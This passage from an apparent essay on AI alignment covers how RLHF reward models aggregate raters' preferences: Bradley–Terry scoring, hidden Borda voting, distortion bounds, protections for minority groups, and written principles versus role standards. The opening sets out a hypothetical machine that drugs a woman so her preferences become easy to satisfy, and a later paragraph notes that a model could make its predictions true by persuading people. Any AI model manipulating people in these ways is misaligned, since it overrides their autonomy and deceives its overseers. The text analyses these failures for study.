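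Uncertainty about which preferences count can also give a system a reason to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that is nearly sure that a person's present preferences are the ones that count. Suppose it is 99% sure of this for Nadia, and leaving her alone scores 10 either way. It could drug her so that she wanted something very easy to supply, which would score 2,000 if her new preferences counted and 0 if they didn't. Drugging her has an expected score of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, which is more than 10, so the machine does it. The system therefore needs some restriction on influencing people that doesn't come from its estimate of what they want.

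### Predicting what people would conclude

Designers might instead have a language model predict what someone would conclude after reflection. To test such a model, researchers could ask 200 people about a difficult question, give them a week to read and discuss it, and compare their new answers with the model's predictions. If 170 people kept their original answers, a rule that always predicts no change would be right 85% of the time, so the researchers would also need to compare the model with that rule.

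Good predictions would show that the model can predict the results of this kind of reflection, but not that the reflection improves people's preferences. In the study of the Allais paradox, the researchers argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. A model might predict exactly which participants would do so without showing whether they had seen a mistake or given in to an expert. A week of reading is also far from full information, and the further the imagined reflection goes beyond what people actually do, the fewer answers there are to check the model against.

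If the model that makes the predictions also takes part in the discussions that test them, it can make its predictions come true by persuading people. Researchers would have to keep it out of those discussions.

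## What trained language models use in place of a welfare measure

Companies that train chatbots show raters a prompt with two possible answers and ask them to pick the better one, rather than trying to work out anyone's idealised utility function. The companies use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a network that scores any answer, and then adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the model it started as. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

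The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If the reward model gives answers *a* and *b* the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), it predicts that a rater will pick *a* with probability

*P*(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))).

The predicted chance that a rater picks *a* is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if *a* leads by one point, and 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 75 out of 100 raters pick *a*, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it was for Ana's utilities.

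### Why the score is not a measure of welfare

A gap of 1.1 doesn't show how strongly any rater prefers an answer. The 75 raters who picked *a* may barely prefer it while the other 25 strongly object to it, or the reverse. Even for one person, the formula treats consistency as strength of preference. Suppose two raters like an answer equally, but one is careful and picks it 95% of the time, and the other is tired and picks it 70%. The formula treats the first rater's preference as about 3.5 times as strong as the second's.

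The rater also judges a piece of text, not its effect on someone's life. If a user asks whether to lend her savings to her brother, the rater may choose between two replies in a minute and will never learn whether the brother paid her back. The raters' choices are not idealised either. Nobody gives them the facts they lack, so if most of them believe a medical myth, an answer that repeats it may score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that models of this kind allow for random errors but not for the systematic ones that psychologists have found. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices also reflect social pressure, addiction and passing fads, and that a preference ordering cannot distinguish these from what a person values.

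### The hidden vote

A company that trains one reward model on many people's choices combines their preferences, whether or not it means to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the model ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often raters prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

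Suppose someone asks a chatbot what is wrong with her novel, and the chatbot can give a frank, cautious or flattering answer. Three of five raters rank the frank answer first, the cautious one second and the flattering one last. The other two rank the cautious answer first, the flattering one second and the frank one last.

| | Preferred to frank | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to flattering | Average | Fitted score |
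|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** | **1.55** |
| Flattering | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The cautious answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the frank one to it. The fitted scores predict that only 42% would. A single set of scores can't match all three percentages, so the best fit matches each answer's average win rate, which is its Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers, and that critics of the method think this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

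If the developers had never generated the flattering answer, the frank one would have won by 60% to 40%. The result depends on an answer that no rater puts first, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. This matters in practice because language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and the number of copies can change the other answers' scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the designers must define "close".

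Small changes in how a company handles its data can also change the voting rule. Many companies replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and the frank answer comes first. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three who like the frank answer best pretended to prefer the flattering answer to the cautious one, the averages would become 60% for frank, 50% for cautious and 40% for flattering.

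In practice, a reward model can't set each score separately, because it uses the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make a simple type of reward model violate unanimity, ranking one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. Training minimises the total error across all comparisons, so the model can rank the unanimous pair wrongly to fit other comparisons that affect the total more.

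The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to university in the United States. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility if the answer mentions the grant, and 20% each gain 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but only 20% of raters prefer that answer, so training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

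Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons of this kind, however many are collected. Ordinary training does recover it if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer. This condition fails for the grant, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about, say, essay tips.

One proposal is to train the reward model to give each answer a spread of possible scores, which at least shows where raters disagree. In a test of this, half the raters' labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the model wasn't told which was which. The test then used pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases. A model that judged each reply by the bottom of its spread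 did so in 13%, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The disagreement in this test was between two instructions, not between people with different interests. Judging an answer by the bottom of its spread also comes close to giving a veto to whoever likes it least.

### How far preference training can fall short

Training on comparisons can miss the answer with the highest average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse the result can be by its *distortion*. This is the highest average utility that any policy could reach divided by the average utility that the training method reaches, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average utility that was possible.

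The analysis assumes that each user's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their utilities multiplied by a number β, which is the same for everyone. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer. If a user would choose the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time, β is about 4.6. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and does not address generalising from one prompt to another.

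Some loss is unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 4.6, and just under 19% of users value answer *a* at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value *a* at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When *a* is compared with another answer, the minority picks *a* 99% of the time, and the majority, whose preference is weak, still picks it 39% of the time. As a result, *a* wins half of its comparisons with each of the other answers, and those answers also split evenly against each other. The company sees only ties, so it can find *a* only by luck, even though the average utility of *a* is about 0.19, compared with about 0.08 for any other answer.

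In general, every method that gets one comparison per user has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. One method achieves exactly this. *Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't use scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in an average comparison. For the novelist, that means always giving the frank answer, which beats both alternatives. If majorities preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* by equal margins, it would give each answer a third of the time.

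| Distortion when β is large | Chatbot may change freely | Chatbot must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

RLHF does so badly in the last column because it may learn its scores from one set of comparisons and use them for another. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve an answer *c* that the original model almost never gives, so the trained chatbot can't give it much either. The chatbot has to choose between *a* and *b*, but their scores depend mostly on how each did against *c*. A tiny minority that loves *b* can raise *b*'s score above *a*'s, even though *a* is much better on average. If the company selects pairs so that one answer depends on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper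 limit.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not claim that real chatbots come close to them. The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the option she prefers reveals nothing about how much she prefers it.

The average depends on how the model compares utility between people, which is an assumption. Putting everyone's utility between 0 and 1 and using a single β fixes a common unit, much as the normalisation rules did. Distortion measures how much welfare a method loses only if that unit is right.

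### Protecting the groups that lose

Average welfare can be high even when one group does badly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single averaged objective systematically serves minority groups less well, though its evidence comes from controlled data with fixed groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the mechanism mathematically. After RLHF, giving slightly more weight to one source of training data may still raise total welfare, and giving more weight to another may lower it. RLHF only makes these effects average to zero, whereas the best weighting would make each of them zero.

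The raters may not represent the users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a company that pools labels from unrepresentative contractors does not optimise for society's preferences.

One remedy, from *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), is to train a separate reward model for each group and then maximise the lowest score among the groups. In a small test, one group of raters wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and the method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

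*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeats this test with minorities of different sizes. The original method served the minority poorly unless the minority made up about 20% of the raters, because it has to learn a small group's preferences from that group's few choices. Their version uses everyone's choices to learn what the groups have in common, and uses each group's own choices only to learn how that group differs. They report that it beats the original method by up to 20% in head-to-head comparisons.

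The groups' scores have no common zero point, so even with better estimates we can't tell which group is worst off. Lowering all of one group's scores by the same amount leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which answer the method picks, as happened when we subtracted 20 from Ana's utilities.

Single comparisons also can't show whether an answer divides people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but anyone who cares about equality would choose the first. If each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents. Two comparisons per rater can distinguish these populations, but only under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

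Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare what each group gets with the best that any single mixture of answers could give that group, rather than comparing groups with each other. Their method keeps a separate mixture for each group and serves each user a blend of the mixtures for her groups. Each comparison she makes between answers updates all of those mixtures, so the groups can overlap. They prove that every group on a list drawn up in advance gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

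Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and then to measure how well each method served everyone as a whole and groups defined by age, gender and knowledge of coffee. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving all four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning on everyone's preferences was worse for the worst-served group than no training at all. The test is exploratory, since they chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. They also treated one person's rating of a coffee as comparable with another's.

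The approach works because a chatbot can give different people different answers, so it can't help when two groups want the same scarce thing. It also compares each group's outcome only with what was possible for that group, so a group with only poor options can have a perfect distortion of 1 and still be badly off.

### Written rules and richer models of value

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Edelman and colleagues call this approach *values-as-text*, and include in it OpenAI's Model Spec and Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a list of written principles. Written principles can mention things that a choice between two answers can't express, such as a user's long-term interests. But Edelman and colleagues object that plain text doesn't commit its authors to any account of what values are, and leaves the language model to interpret it. They warn that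 vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching. For example, a moderation system may ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

A written instruction to serve a user's well-being also doesn't specify which theory of well-being the model should follow. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the tenth time tonight whether his headache could be a tumour. Reassuring him again would satisfy his present wish and bring him some relief. On reflection, he might want the chatbot to stop and suggest that he see a doctor. An objective list that includes health might also support this, even if he would never agree to it. Halpern and colleagues add that a list of principles combines many people's views, and that someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict.

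Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would record why people want things as well as what they want. A preference ordering can show that a woman puts her career before her family, but not whether she does so from ambition or because of pressure from others, which a thick model would record. It would also record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, which could help a system apply that value in a situation the person had never considered. Edelman and colleagues want these models to separate lasting values from addictions and fads, represent shared norms as well as individual aims, and carry over to new cases.

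Edelman and colleagues argue that idealising preferences requires judgements that the preferences themselves can't settle, such as what counts as full information or which conditions make a choice unreliable. Similarly, the ideal adviser needed to know what was good for a person before she could give advice. But a thick model requires such judgements too, because its designers need a view about what is worth caring about to classify one wish as a value and another as a fad. Edelman and colleagues say they impose no single picture of the good life, only limits on what can count as a value. Those limits could still exclude something that a person sincerely cares about. They also acknowledge that their approach remains mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

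### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that even one person's preferences would give a broad assistant no stable target, because they change over time, differ between situations, and are often formed on the spot from the person's reasons and values. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For anything broader, they want an AI system to meet the standards of its social role. A general assistant should do what a good assistant would do, just as a good pharmacist checks whether two medicines are safe together even if the customer would rather not wait.

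They object to combining many people's preferences partly because the calculation is intractable and people can gain by misreporting what they want. They also think it mixes different kinds of judgement. A rater asked whether an answer is honest may pick the one she prefers overall, and the reward model's training data don't show which question she answered. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system instead. A tutor and a legal adviser could then follow different standards, and nobody would need to build one machine that maximises humanity's preferences.

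Following a standard would avoid several of the problems with reward models. A standard requiring an AI university adviser to mention financial aid to anyone who might qualify protects low-income students, even if few of them rate the adviser's answers. The adviser needs to know only who might qualify, not how much the aid is worth to each student.

A defender of welfare measures can reply that roles and norms also need a justification, and that much of that justification has to come from how people fare. A role can have clear standards and still be bad for people. For example, a good casino host keeps gamblers at the table, and an AI system that met that standard perfectly would do a lot of harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm, which would rule out the casino host. But benefit and harm are changes in welfare, so applying these criteria requires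 some account of what makes a life go better or worse.

They could answer that people should accept standards for reasons they can give one another, including respect and autonomy as well as welfare. That seems right, and it explains why a doctor shouldn't deceive a patient even for the patient's own good. It is less helpful when everyone has a reasonable claim and the standard must favour some people over others.

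Suppose patients and staff at a clinic have to agree on how an AI system should allocate appointments. They could choose "first come, first served", which favours people who can telephone at eight in the morning, or "sickest first", which favours those who would suffer most from waiting. To choose fairly, they have to judge how much a delay harms each kind of patient. They can make this judgement roughly, in public, and revise it later, which is safer than leaving it to a number inside a reward model. But if they choose "sickest first", the system will have to compare patients' welfare every morning.
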